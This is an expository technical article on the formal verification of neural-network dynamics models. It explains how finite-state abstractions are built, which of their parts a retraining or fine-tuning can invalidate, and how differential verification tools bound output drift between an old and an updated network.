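# Reusing a finite abstraction of a neural dynamics model after the model is retrained or fine-tuned

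## What is a finite abstraction of a neural dynamics model, and why does retraining put it in doubt?

A neural dynamics model is a neural network that predicts how a system moves. It takes the current state x and, if the system can be controlled, a control input u, and returns the state one time step later, x′ = f(x, u). For a cart balancing a pole, the state is the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. Engineers train such models on recorded data when the physics is too complicated to write down, then use them to plan or to train controllers. A world model is a learned model of an environment that an agent uses to predict and plan, and the part that predicts the next state is a neural dynamics model.

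Proving that such a model never reaches a forbidden state is hard because it has infinitely many states. Even a million safe simulated runs can miss a starting state that leads to a forbidden one. A finite abstraction replaces the infinite state space with a finite graph. The nodes are cells, regions that together cover the state space. An arrow from cell q to cell r, called a transition, means that the model may send some state in q into r. A program can search the whole graph, so questions about all trajectories of the model become questions about all paths in the graph.

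This works only if the graph leaves out nothing the model can do. Write f(q, u) for the set of all outputs the model produces from states in q under input u. The abstraction is sound if, for every cell q and every input u,

f(q, u) ⊆ the union of q's recorded successors under u.

If a trajectory starts in cell q₀, then by the inclusion its next state lies in some recorded successor q₁ of q₀, the one after that in a recorded successor of q₁, and so on. Every trajectory therefore has a matching path in the graph, so if no path from q₀ reaches an unsafe cell, no trajectory starting there does either. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) treats a formal relation of this kind as central to the method, because without it a result about the graph could not transfer back to the original system.

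A sound graph has an arrow for every move the model can make, but it may also have arrows for moves the model cannot make, so a path into an unsafe cell may be a false alarm. A missing arrow, or non-transition, means that a move is impossible, which someone has to prove.

### Building the graph

Yang, Mo and colleagues (2024) give the plainest form of the construction in *A Transition System Abstraction Framework for Neural Network Dynamical System Models*. They partition the state space into cells and compute a reach enclosure for each one, a set that contains every output of the model on that cell. They record a transition from the cell to every cell that its enclosure touches, then check the resulting graph with a model checker, a program that decides whether a graph satisfies a specification. Their examples are small handwriting models with 20 ReLU neurons, abstracted into 27 or 28 cells.

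For a simple safety specification, the check first marks the unsafe cells, then repeatedly marks every cell with an arrow into a marked cell until nothing changes. If the model has control inputs, the check marks a cell only if every input has an arrow from that cell into a marked cell. The cells left unmarked form the winning set, from which a suitable controller can guarantee safety.

The proof by Yang and colleagues covers only the model. To extend the guarantee to the true system, they also consider a bound ε on the distance between the model's prediction and the true system, and they require an enclosure to fit inside its target cell with a margin of at least ε on every side. They also delete some arrows from a cell to itself, based on sampled traces, because a short time step makes almost every cell appear to loop. If the model can stay in the cell for a step, deleting that arrow makes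 the abstraction unsound.

### Bound propagation and branch and bound

Everything above depends on the enclosures. The usual way to get one is bound propagation: start from the bounds of the cell and push them through the network layer by layer. A toy network, made up for illustration, shows how this goes. It has one state variable between 0 and 3, no control input, and two ReLU neurons (a ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise):

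f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1.5) + 0.2

Let the cells be L = [0, 1], M = [1, 2] and H = [2, 3], and suppose H is unsafe. We want to know which cells the state can reach from M.

The crudest method tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. On M, the first neuron lies in [1, 2] and the second in [0, 0.5], so the output lies between 1 − 2·0.5 + 0.2 = 0.2 and 2 − 0 + 0.2 = 2.2. This interval touches all three cells, so the abstraction gets an arrow from M to the unsafe cell. The bounds are correct but loose, because they combine the smallest value of one neuron with the largest value of the other, and no single x produces both.

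Better methods, among them the widely used CROWN, carry straight lines in x instead of plain numbers. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output lies below the line u(z − l)/(u − l) and above the line αz for any α from 0 to 1. Here z = x − 1.5 runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so the second neuron lies below 0.5x − 0.5. Taking α = 0 for the lower line gives

x − 2(0.5x − 0.5) + 0.2 = 1.2 ≤ f(x) ≤ x + 0.2 ≤ 2.2.

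The arrow from M to L disappears. The arrow to H stays.

To check whether that last arrow is real, we pose a verification query: do all inputs in M give outputs below 2? Branch and bound answers such queries by splitting them into subproblems. The bound here is loose because the second neuron is on for some inputs in M and off for others, so we split on that neuron. Where it is off (x ≤ 1.5), f(x) = x + 0.2, which ranges from 1.2 to 1.7. Where it is on (x ≥ 1.5), f(x) = 3.2 − x, which has the same range. Both halves stay below 2, which completes the proof. Choosing α = ½ would have settled this toy case without a split, but in networks with hundreds of neurons, no choice of slopes removes all the looseness in general. Each further split can double the number of subproblems, so hard queries quickly need a lot of computation. The record of the splits, called the specification tree, is worth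 keeping because a later proof may be able to start from it.

The other two cells, L and H, need no splitting. The output runs from 0.2 to 1.2 on both. The final graph has arrows from L to L and M, from M to M only, and from H to L and M. No path from L or M enters H, so the toy model is safe if it starts in either.

### Why nobody wants to build it twice

Dividing each of n state dimensions into k pieces gives kⁿ cells. With m control inputs, the construction needs m·kⁿ reach enclosures, not counting any that branch and bound adds. Halving the cell width in every dimension to get more precise results multiplies this count by 2ⁿ.

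*Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti, 2024) builds an abstraction of a neural model of a cart and pole. The model has four state dimensions and two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Dividing the dimensions into 20, 20, 24 and 20 pieces gives 192,000 cells. CROWN runs once for each cell and each of the two inputs (push left and push right), or 384,000 times in total. Building the abstraction took 236 seconds on 12 processor cores, or about 0.6 milliseconds per cell and input.

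The computation is quick in four dimensions, but at the same rate, with two inputs and 20 divisions per dimension, it would take about 22 hours in six dimensions and a year in eight. This rough extrapolation is probably too low, because it assumes that the time to compute each enclosure stays fixed as the system grows. *Efficient Neural Hybrid System Learning and Transition System Abstraction for Dynamical Systems* (2024) points out that each enclosure also takes more computation for larger networks.

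*Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2023) reports that the transition relation grows with the square of the number of cells and linearly with the number of inputs, and that memory is a main bottleneck of the approach. For the cart and pole, a full table would have about 74 billion entries. Most are non-transitions, which a program doesn't have to store, but each still requires a proof that the transition cannot happen.

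### An early instance with noise: Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti

Real systems are noisy, and yes-or-no arrows describe them poorly because under Gaussian noise almost any cell can follow any other with some tiny probability. *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) handles noise by abstracting the model into an interval Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process assigns one probability to each move between cells under each input, but the chance of moving from cell q to cell r depends on where in q the state is. The interval version instead stores lower and upper bounds on that chance over all states in q.

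They first stretch and rotate the coordinates so that the noise is the same in every direction, which gives a closed formula for the probability of landing in a rectangular cell. For each cell and input, they bound the network between two linear functions and enclose its outputs in a convex set around the values at the cell's corners. They then compute the probability range by finding the points in this set where centring the noise makes landing in r least and most likely. To reduce computation, they mostly replace the convex set with a box, which leaves only a few candidate points to check but widens the ranges.

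The controller must then perform well whichever probabilities an adversary chooses within the ranges. For each cell, this gives guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability of meeting the specification. Where the bounds are far apart, the method splits the cells responsible for the gap and repeats the analysis, so it uses small cells only where they are needed to tighten the bounds.

They ran three case studies on a laptop processor, each with a separate network for every control input:

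| State dimensions | Inputs | Each network | Final abstraction | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 layers of 20 neurons | 1,500 cells | about 65 seconds |
| 3 (a car overtaking an obstacle) | 7 | 4 layers of 50 | roughly a fifth of the matching uniform grid | about 36 minutes |
| 5 | 3 | 5 layers of 100 | about 15,000 cells | about 2 hours |

A uniform grid of 15,000 cells in five dimensions would have fewer than seven divisions per dimension, so the abstraction relies heavily on selective splitting. Building it took 1.5 of the 2 hours.

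Building an abstraction has since become much faster. Mathiesen and colleagues store the probability ranges for each dimension separately, which works when the noise is independent across dimensions. In their comparison on the same uniform cart-and-pole grid, the method of Adams and colleagues took 42,326 seconds, almost twelve hours, to build the abstraction, while theirs took the 236 seconds given above. Memory use fell from 1,591 to 611 megabytes. However, the time to compute the guarantees rose from under 4 seconds to 551, so building is now less than a third of the total. This limits the time reuse can save, because keeping old transitions shortens only the building step.

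The faster method's guarantees were still poor. For the specification that the cart and pole stay within bounds for ten steps, the guaranteed probability averaged over cells was 0.004, compared with 0.000 for the older method. It rose by as much as 0.41 in some cells but was close to zero on most of the grid.

To reduce that looseness, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, record the probability of landing somewhere in a group of cells instead of a range for each cell. They prove that this never gives looser guarantees for the same partition. On a three-dimensional vehicle with 27,001 cells and ten inputs, the average gap between lower and upper bounds shrank from 0.497 to 0.260, but computing the controller took 24.4 minutes instead of 6.8. They did not test the method on a neural dynamics model.

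Another approach is to shrink the state before dividing it. In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) compress the state with a neural network and build a sound abstraction in the smaller space, including for a 26-dimensional system under neural-network control. However, they model the dynamics in that space with a kernel-based regression that has its own error bounds, not with a plain neural network. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes how to skip the graph and look for a proof certificate, a function whose properties imply the specification.

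The number of cells in a grid still grows exponentially with the dimension of the state space. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, lists combinatorial explosion among the practical limits of discrete abstractions. The networks in current world models are also far larger than any in the table.

### Why the weights change

All of this would need to be done only once if the model stayed fixed, but it rarely does. Engineers retrain it when new data arrive. A robot might adapt its model while running because it has picked up a heavier load or its tyres have worn. Engineers may also adjust a few weights to repair a bad prediction, or compress the model to fit on a small chip by rounding the weights to fewer bits or deleting some of them. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive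 model as they interact with their environment while building a symbolic abstraction for verification, so their models would be updated routinely.

Each of these changes produces a new function f. The old proof was a chain of inequalities containing the old weights, so it establishes the inclusion f(q, u) ⊆ successors only for the old f. Better accuracy does not guarantee that the inclusion still holds, because accuracy is an average over test data and soundness concerns every state in every cell. A retrained model can predict better almost everywhere and still map a small part of one cell into a cell that the old model never reached from there.

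In the toy network, changing one number can make the old graph wrong. If an update changes the −1.5 inside the second neuron to −1.9, the peak of f on M rises from 1.7 to 2.1, and states between 1.8 and 2 now land in the unsafe cell H. The old graph has no arrow from M to H, so anyone searching it would still conclude that M is safe. If the update had changed the number to −1.7 instead, the peak would be 1.9 and every arrow in the graph would still be correct. The old proof alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

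## Which parts of the abstraction can a weight update make false?

The partition into cells stays valid after any weight update, and the recorded transitions can go out of date without doing harm. Every other part of a finite abstraction can become false, including the reach enclosures, the non-transitions, the bounds in stored specification trees, the winning set, and the allowance for the gap between the model and the real system. A model small enough to work out by hand shows why.

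### Four cells and two updates

Take one state variable x between 0 and 1, no control input, and a made-up network with a single ReLU:

f(x) = 0.5x + b − 0.3·ReLU(x − 0.5), with b = 0.22

The ReLU is off below x = 0.5, where f has slope 0.5, and on above it, where the slope is 0.2. Because f is increasing, its range on a cell runs from its value at the left end to its value at the right end, so the enclosures here are exact. The table gives the range of f on four cells and the successors of each cell, for the original b and two updated values.

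| Cell | b = 0.22 | b = 0.245 | b = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ = [0, 0.25] | [0.22, 0.345] → q₁, q₂ | [0.245, 0.37] → q₁, q₂ | [0.26, 0.385] → q₂ |
| q₂ = [0.25, 0.5] | [0.345, 0.47] → q₂ | [0.37, 0.495] → q₂ | [0.385, 0.51] → q₂, q₃ |
| q₃ = [0.5, 0.75] | [0.47, 0.52] → q₂, q₃ | [0.495, 0.545] → q₂, q₃ | [0.51, 0.56] → q₃ |
| q₄ = [0.75, 1] | [0.52, 0.57] → q₃ | [0.545, 0.595] → q₃ | [0.56, 0.61] → q₃ |

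With b = 0.22, no arrow leads from q₁ or q₂ to q₃ or q₄, so a state that starts below 0.5 stays below 0.5 forever.

Suppose retraining moves b to 0.245. Every range shifts up by 0.025, but no successor list changes, and the safety claim still holds.

If retraining instead moves b to 0.26, q₂ gains q₃ as a successor, because f(0.5) = 0.51. The moves from q₁ to itself and from q₃ to q₂ become impossible. The safety claim is now false, even for trajectories that start away from the edge of q₂. A trajectory that starts at 0 goes through 0.26, 0.39, 0.455 and 0.4875, then passes 0.5 on its fifth step.

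### Why only missing arrows matter

The old graph is sound for the new model if its successor lists include every move the new model can make. With b = 0.26, the new model goes from q₁ only to q₂, which is in the old list for q₁, {q₁, q₂}. From q₂ it can reach 0.51, which lies in q₃, but the old list for q₂ is only {q₂}. Adding an arrow from q₂ to q₃ makes the old graph sound again, although two of its other arrows now represent moves the new model cannot make.

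Those two arrows make the abstraction less precise. Under the new model, a state in q₃ never returns to q₂, but the graph still has the arrow from q₃ to q₂, so it can't be used to prove this.

*Learning-based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems* (Hashimoto, Saoud et al., 2020) proves a general result that explains why extra arrows are harmless for safety. If two graphs have the same cells, and every successor list in graph B is contained in the matching list in graph A, then the winning set of B contains the winning set of A. The proof follows the computation round by round and shows that removing successors can only make it easier for a cell to stay in the set. Out-of-date arrows may therefore exclude some cells from the winning set, but they never let in a cell that doesn't belong there. The paper isn't about neural networks, but this step uses only the graph, so it applies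 to them too.

Only the non-transitions therefore need new proofs, but they are most of what there is to prove. They make up 10 of the 16 pairs of cells in this example and nearly all of the pairs for the cart and pole.

If an enclosure of the new model's outputs from a cell q lies inside the union of q's old successors, every non-transition from q still holds, so one enclosure can check them all. This takes one enclosure per cell and input, as many as building the abstraction from scratch, so the asymmetry alone saves no enclosures. But the asymmetry does allow rough bounds, as long as they keep the new outputs inside the old successors. For many cells, comparing the output drift with the margin may be enough.

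The asymmetry also depends on the graph recording only what *may* happen. Adams and colleagues instead use probability ranges, and an update can make either bound false. If the stored range is 0.3 to 0.5 and the new model's probability falls to 0.2 for some states in the cell, the lower bound is wrong, and a controller that relies on reaching the next cell has a lower chance of success than guaranteed. Widening a range can't make a true bound false, but narrowing it requires a proof that the new bounds hold.

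The same problem arises in *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (Sağlam, Nazeri and colleagues, 2025). Its abstraction records the cells that the system may reach, and also the cells that it is certain to reach eventually if the controller keeps choosing the same input. If a weight update makes one of these certain moves impossible, the controller could wait for it forever. Such a graph therefore needs checking for moves that the update removes as well as moves that it adds.

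### The rest of the inventory

The partition contains no weights, so it is still a partition after any update, but it may suit the new model poorly. The selective splitting used by Adams and colleagues fits the cells to the old model, and the new one may need small cells in other places. Their cells are also rectangles only in coordinates stretched to fit the noise, so if engineers re-estimate the noise when they retrain, the old cells may lose the shape that the probability formula needs. Cells in a compressed state space, like those of Reed and colleagues, are even more easily invalidated, because retraining the network that compresses the state changes which real states each cell contains.

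New data may also show that the system visits states outside the region the cells cover. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, distinguish this enlargement of the input domain from fine-tuning, although both can happen in the same round of development. Enlarging an abstraction's domain means adding cells. The old cells stay, but arrows from them may now lead into the new ones.

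Reach enclosures are the part that a weight update most easily makes false. With b = 0.245, the outputs of q₂ go up to 0.495, so the old enclosure [0.345, 0.47] is false, although the successor list computed from it is still correct. Almost any change makes a tight enclosure false, though a loose one may remain true. The successor list may also remain correct, because it rounds the enclosure outwards to whole cells.

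A weight update can make the bounds for each case in a specification tree false, but not the tree's on-or-off splits, which cover every input whatever the weights are. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) observe that the tree refers only to the neurons in the architecture, so a verifier can use it to guide the proof for any updated network with the same architecture. The verifier still has to recompute the bounds, because they contain the old weights. For instance, when −1.5 becomes −1.9 in the earlier toy network, the split still covers every input, but some outputs in the "off" case now reach 2 or more.

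Cheng and Yan list other results that a verifier might have kept, including a Lipschitz constant (a bound on how much the output can change per unit change in the input), a set of possible neuron values at each layer, and a simplified network whose outputs cover those of the original. After fine-tuning, any of these may no longer hold. The layer sets can still serve as candidates, but the verifier has to check that the new layers still map each set into the next. The simplified network is reusable only if its outputs also cover those of the new network.

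The winning set's correctness rests on the graph, so the set and its controller remain valid if the old graph is still sound. If the old graph is missing an arrow, whether they remain valid depends on the specification. With b = 0.26, the new arrow from q₂ to q₃ empties the winning set for "stay below 0.5", because q₂ now leads out of that region and q₁ leads to q₂. For "stay below 0.75", the winning set is q₁, q₂ and q₃ both before and after the update.

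### Why retraining is unlike editing a program

Programmers have long reused proofs when software changes. An edit usually changes a small part of a large program, so a verifier can recheck that part and whatever depends on it, and reuse the rest of the proof. Ugare and colleagues point out that most network updates change the weights across one or many layers, which they consider a harder problem.

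We can't assume in advance that a weight update will leave any given cell of the abstraction unaffected. Every output depends on b, so changing it moved all four ranges in the table. Changing only the weight −0.3 would leave q₁ and q₂ unchanged, because that weight acts only where the ReLU is on. Retraining usually changes every weight a little, though, and then no cell is exempt in this way. However, a small update usually changes each output only slightly, whereas a one-character edit to a program can reverse what it does.

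Hashimoto and colleagues carry a whole abstraction through a series of updates, but their method relies on the system staying fixed, and retraining changes it. They estimate an unknown part of the system by Gaussian process regression, which gives a prediction and an error range at each state. Under an assumption about how smooth the unknown part is, each batch of data yields an interval that is guaranteed to contain the true value. They intersect this interval with the earlier ones, so the intervals can only shrink, transitions can only disappear, and the winning set can only grow. They update transitions only near the new data, which is safe because the transitions elsewhere are at worst redundant.

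Sağlam and colleagues obtain the same one-way behaviour from a known limit on how fast the system's response varies from state to state and a known range for the noise. New samples tighten the bounds, and a specialised algorithm updates the winning set without re-solving the whole problem.

Both methods require every interval to contain the same true value. A retrained network is a different function, so intersecting its enclosures with the old ones is a mistake. For q₂, the ranges at b = 0.22 and b = 0.26 are [0.345, 0.47] and [0.385, 0.51]. Their intersection, [0.385, 0.47], leaves out the outputs that make the new model unsafe.

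### The allowance for model error

The abstraction so far covers only the model. To cover the real system as well, it needs an allowance for the model's error, like the bound ε that Yang and colleagues use. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) requires such a bound to hold at every state in the region of interest, and measures the error by its largest value in any coordinate. Enlarging every enclosure by ε on each side then makes the graph sound for the real system.

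Model error can change whether a proof survives an update. Suppose ε = 0.02 in the four-cell example. With b = 0.22, the range of q₂ grows to [0.325, 0.49], which is still inside q₂, so the real system also stays below 0.5. With b = 0.245 and the same ε, the range grows to [0.35, 0.515] and extends into q₃. The update to b = 0.245 leaves every successor list of the model unchanged, but the proof no longer holds for the real system unless the new model's error is below 0.005.

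Engineers also cannot reuse the old ε, because it measures the old model's errors. If the real system has not changed, then by the triangle inequality the new model's error is at most the old ε plus the output drift, which in the example is 0.02 + 0.025 = 0.045. This bound is valid but does not help, because enclosures enlarged this much always contain the old enlarged ones and so never give a tighter graph.

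If the old graph included a correct allowance for model error, it was a sound abstraction of the real system, and retraining the model does not change that system. The old guarantee and the controller built from the graph therefore remain valid for the real system, however far the weights move. (This is a deduction from the definitions, not a published result.) A new abstraction is needed if the system itself has changed, or if someone wants a guarantee about the new model's own predictions or the tighter guarantees that a better model might give.

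Engineers often estimate the allowance statistically. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a neural dynamics model in every training epoch, using trajectories from the latest controller. They then use conformal prediction, which ranks the model's errors on calibration trajectories and takes one near the high end as the allowance. In one version, they use 900 trajectories and take the 811th smallest error score, so a new trajectory stays within the allowance with probability at least 0.9. Each score compares a real trajectory with the model's predictions, so changing the weights changes the scores. The predictions also depend on the controller, so a new controller requires a new calibration even if the weights stay fixed.

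If the system has not changed, engineers can recalibrate without collecting new data by running the new model on the old recordings, provided that it was not trained on them. But the resulting guarantee is weaker than the definition above requires, because it holds with high probability for a random trajectory rather than with certainty for every state.

If the real system has changed, the old recordings may no longer represent it. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, keep the model fixed in this case and update only a set of possible disturbances, which plays the role of ε. They fit the set so that the model's predicted ranges contain all measured behaviour. If they fit p parameters to m test cases, the expected probability of covering a new, similar case is at least

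1 − p/(m + 1).

With 12 parameters, a guarantee of 99% would take 1,199 test cases. The paper's brake-system experiment has eight test cases, which the paper describes as enough to demonstrate the method but too few for a useful guarantee.

Until new measurements arrive, Lützow and colleagues enlarge the set by a margin based on engineering judgement and repeat the safety analysis. This gives no statistical guarantee. Once they have measurements, they refit the set and choose how much of the old set to keep, from all of it if the system is unchanged to none if it has changed substantially.

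Their approach suggests that after a small change in the system, engineers could keep the weights and enlarge only the allowance instead of retraining. Every enclosure of the model would stay valid and only need widening. In the four-cell example with b = 0.22, the allowance can grow to just under 0.03 before q₂ gains an arrow to q₃.

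## How far can the model's predictions move when its weights move a little?

The output drift on a cell is the largest difference between the old and the new model's outputs over all states in that cell. Sampling can miss it, so a sound bound has to be computed from the weights. The fastest method uses only the size of the weight change. Passing the cell through both networks together takes more computation, but the bounds can be many times tighter.

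### A bound from the size of the weight change

Write z₀ = x for the input of a ReLU network and zᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢzᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ) for the output of layer i, where Wᵢ is a matrix of weights and bᵢ a vector of biases. (The last layer usually has no ReLU, but the argument is the same.) An update changes the weights to W′ᵢ = Wᵢ + ΔWᵢ and the biases to b′ᵢ = bᵢ + Δbᵢ, so the same input now produces z′ᵢ. Before the ReLU, the two networks differ at layer i by

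W′ᵢ(z′ᵢ₋₁ − zᵢ₋₁) + ΔWᵢzᵢ₋₁ + Δbᵢ.

The first term is the difference that arose in earlier layers, passed through the new weights. The other two come from the change in layer i. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses this equation with the opposite sign.

Now let dᵢ be the length of the difference z′ᵢ − zᵢ, and let ‖W‖, the norm of W, be the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so

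dᵢ ≤ ‖W′ᵢ‖·dᵢ₋₁ + ‖ΔWᵢ‖·‖zᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Δbᵢ‖.

Both networks receive the same input, so d₀ = 0. This inequality follows from the published equation in one routine step. The worked figures below are illustrative, not published results.

Take three layers without biases. Suppose every matrix has norm 2 before and after the update, and every weight change has norm 0.01. For an input of length 1, the old activations have length at most 2 after the first layer and 4 after the second. The recursion then gives

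d₁ ≤ 2·0 + 0.01·1 = 0.01

d₂ ≤ 2·0.01 + 0.01·2 = 0.04

d₃ ≤ 2·0.04 + 0.01·4 = 0.12.

If a state variable runs from −1 to 1 and the grid divides it into 20 pieces, each cell is 0.1 wide. A bound of 0.12 allows an output to move by more than one cell width, even though no weight changed by more than 0.01.

With L such layers the bound is L × 0.01 × 2ᴸ⁻¹, which is about 51 for ten layers. Later layers amplify the effect of a change in an early layer, and a change in a late layer acts on activations that earlier layers have already amplified. In the three-layer example, each layer's change adds 0.04 to the bound. If the matrices had norm 1, the bound for ten layers would be 0.1.

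The true drift is usually much smaller than the bound. The recursion assumes that, at every layer, the difference points in the direction the weight matrix stretches most and no ReLU sets any of it to zero. No single input is likely to meet all these conditions.

A finite abstraction needs only the one-step bound of 0.12, because each transition starts again from a whole cell. If we compared whole trajectories of the two models instead, the bound would also grow from step to step. The states could differ by 0.12 after one step, so the second step would begin with d₀ = 0.12, and its bound would be 8·0.12 + 0.12 = 1.08, provided that the old model's state still has length at most 1.

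### Why one figure does not suit every cell

A single bound for the whole state space has to use the largest activation norm that occurs anywhere in it. Most cells have smaller activations, and in many cells some of the changed weights have no effect because their neurons are inactive.

The four-cell network from the previous section computes f(x) = 0.5x + 0.22 − 0.3·ReLU(x − 0.5). We can treat it as a hidden layer holding x and ReLU(x − 0.5), followed by an output layer with weights 0.5 and −0.3. Suppose retraining changes only the second output weight, from −0.3 to −0.34.

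| Cell | Range of ReLU(x − 0.5) | Bound from norms, using this cell's activations | True drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ = [0, 0.25] | 0 | 0.010 | 0 |
| q₂ = [0.25, 0.5] | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |
| q₃ = [0.5, 0.75] | 0 to 0.25 | 0.032 | 0.01 |
| q₄ = [0.75, 1] | 0 to 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.02 |

A global bound would be 0.045 for all four cells, even though the predictions on q₁ and q₂ don't change. Using each cell's own activations tightens the bound, but the norm still includes the activation x, whose weight did not change.

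In this example only the last layer changes, as happens when engineers freeze the rest of a network during fine-tuning. The last hidden layer then produces exactly the same values as before, and the change in the output is exactly

ΔW_L·z_(L−1) + Δb_L.

If the old abstraction stored the range [lₖ, uₖ] of each neuron k in the last hidden layer, then the change in output j is at most

Δbⱼ + the sum over k of max(ΔWⱼₖ·lₖ, ΔWⱼₖ·uₖ),

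and replacing max with min gives the lower bound. Nobody has to pass bounds through the earlier layers again. The result can still be loose when several neurons vary together, but it gives the exact drift in all four cells above. It also gives the direction of the change. On q₄ the output falls by up to 0.02 and never rises, so the update cannot create a transition from q₄ to a higher cell.

For the cart-and-pole model described earlier, with 256 neurons in its last hidden layer and four outputs, this takes about two thousand multiplications per cell and input. By comparison, the matrix between its two hidden layers alone has 65,536 weights. The disadvantage is that storing two numbers per neuron for 384,000 pairs of cell and input takes about 790 megabytes at four bytes per number, more than the 611 megabytes that Mathiesen and colleagues needed to build the abstraction. Bound propagation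 computes these ranges anyway, but the program has to save them when it builds the abstraction.

The norm recursion still has one advantage. It does not depend on the direction of the weight change, so one calculation covers every update up to a given size, as a proof about a network with interval weights would.

### Passing a cell through both networks at once

When every layer changes, subtracting one network's output range from the other's gives a bound on the difference between their predictions, but the bound can be much too loose. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) gives an example in which one network computes 2x and the other 2.1x, for x between −1 and 1. Their ranges are [−2, 2] and [−2.1, 2.1], and subtracting them gives [−4.1, 4.1]. The true difference is 0.1x, which stays within [−0.1, 0.1]. Subtracting the ranges allows for the impossible case in which one network receives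 x = 1 and the other x = −1.

Keeping x as a symbol fixes this while everything is linear, since 2.1x − 2x = 0.1x. But if each network applies a ReLU to its result, the problem returns:

| Method | Bounds on ReLU(2.1x) − ReLU(2x) |
|---|---|
| Subtract two plain ranges | [−2, 2.1] |
| Enclose each ReLU between two parallel lines in x, then subtract | [−1.05, 1.10] |
| Track the difference itself | [−0.1, 0.1] |
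| True range | [0, 0.1] |

The first row comes from the *ReluDiff* paper, and the others follow from the same example. In the second row, each network has an unknown error that depends on where its ReLU lies between the two lines. Subtracting the bounds adds these errors as if they were unrelated, but they are almost equal and should nearly cancel. In the third row, the difference before the ReLU is at most 0.1 in size, and the ReLU cannot increase it.

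Differential verification applies this idea to a whole network:

1. Give both networks the same cell as input and set the difference to zero.
2. At each linear layer, compute the ranges of the neurons in both networks. Then update the difference with the equation given earlier, keeping separate bounds for each neuron instead of a single length.
3. At each ReLU, compare the neuron's range in the two networks. If it is on in both, the difference stays the same, and if it is off in both, the difference becomes zero. If it could be on or off in both, the new difference lies somewhere between zero and the old one. The remaining combinations have rules of their own.
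4. At the output, read off the range of the difference for each state variable. If the range is too wide, split the cell and repeat on each part.

The result is a sound drift bound for the cell, ready to compare with its margin.

Comparing a network with an exact copy of itself is a simple test of a method that bounds the difference between two networks' outputs, because the difference is zero everywhere. Paulsen and colleagues report that ReluDiff proves the difference is zero in under a second. They also joined the two copies into one network and ran two single-network verifiers on it. DeepPoly could not prove the result in any amount of time, and ReluVal timed out after several hours.

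The method pairs each neuron with its counterpart, so both networks need the same number of layers. Their widths can differ, because a program can pad the narrower layers with zeros. Ordinary retraining and fine-tuning keep the architecture, so they meet this condition.

### From ReluDiff to VeryDiff

ReluDiff established the approach in 2020. It proved 745 of 842 properties on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, digit recognition and activity recognition, while no other tool compared proved more than 413. Its main weakness was that it often used plain numbers when a neuron could be either on or off, discarding how the difference depends on the input.

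Later that year, Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, replaced those numbers with tilted planes. They also introduced new symbols for some of the uncertain differences, so that errors could cancel in later layers. Their worked example rounds the weights of a small network to whole numbers and bounds the change in its output:

| Method | Bounds on the change |
|---|---|
| Subtract separate bounds | [−21.83, 21.12] |
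| ReluDiff | [−3.11, 2.56] |
| Tilted planes | [−1.97, 1.42] |
| Tilted planes and new symbols | [−1.65, 1.18] |

Most of the improvement comes simply from tracking the difference between the two networks. In reported tests on 49 networks, NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff and up to five times more accurate. *DiffRNN* (2020) extends the approach to recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step. Some of their units multiply two nonlinear functions together, which makes the difference between two such units harder to bound.

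*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and Janzen, 2025) presents VeryDiff, a tool that uses zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding fixed directions, each multiplied by a variable between −1 and 1. Linear layers map one zonotope exactly to another. VeryDiff tracks a zonotope for each network and a third for their difference, and all three share variables, so common terms cancel. Each neuron in a pair can be on, off or uncertain, and only three of the nine combinations require an extra error term in the difference. The paper proves that the third zonotope contains the true difference for every input in the region, which is the guarantee a sound abstraction needs.

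They tested whether the outputs of a network and its pruned version, which has some neurons removed, differ by less than a tolerance ε throughout a given input region (ε-equivalence). Each query was limited to two minutes on one processor core. The other two tools in the table are general verifiers, and α,β-CROWN combines the CROWN bounds with branch and bound.

| Benchmark | Queries | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Proved by Marabou |
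|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 5 inputs, ε = 0.05 | 306 | 150 | 121 | 110 |
| Handwritten digits, 784 inputs, ε = 1 | 701 | 352 | 175 | 10 |

VeryDiff also found counterexamples for 153 of the aircraft queries, leaving three undecided. On the aircraft queries that both tools solved, its median speedup over α,β-CROWN was 15. The median on the digits was 517, but Teuber and colleagues warn that this may be exaggerated, because their settings made α,β-CROWN spend 80% of its time refining bounds. In a separate comparison on the property that NeuroDiff checks, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of 43 on the aircraft networks and 4.5 on the digits. The speedup of more than 300 reported in the abstract is for a classification property, so it has little bearing on drift in a dynamics model.

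### What happens after retraining, and where the method fails

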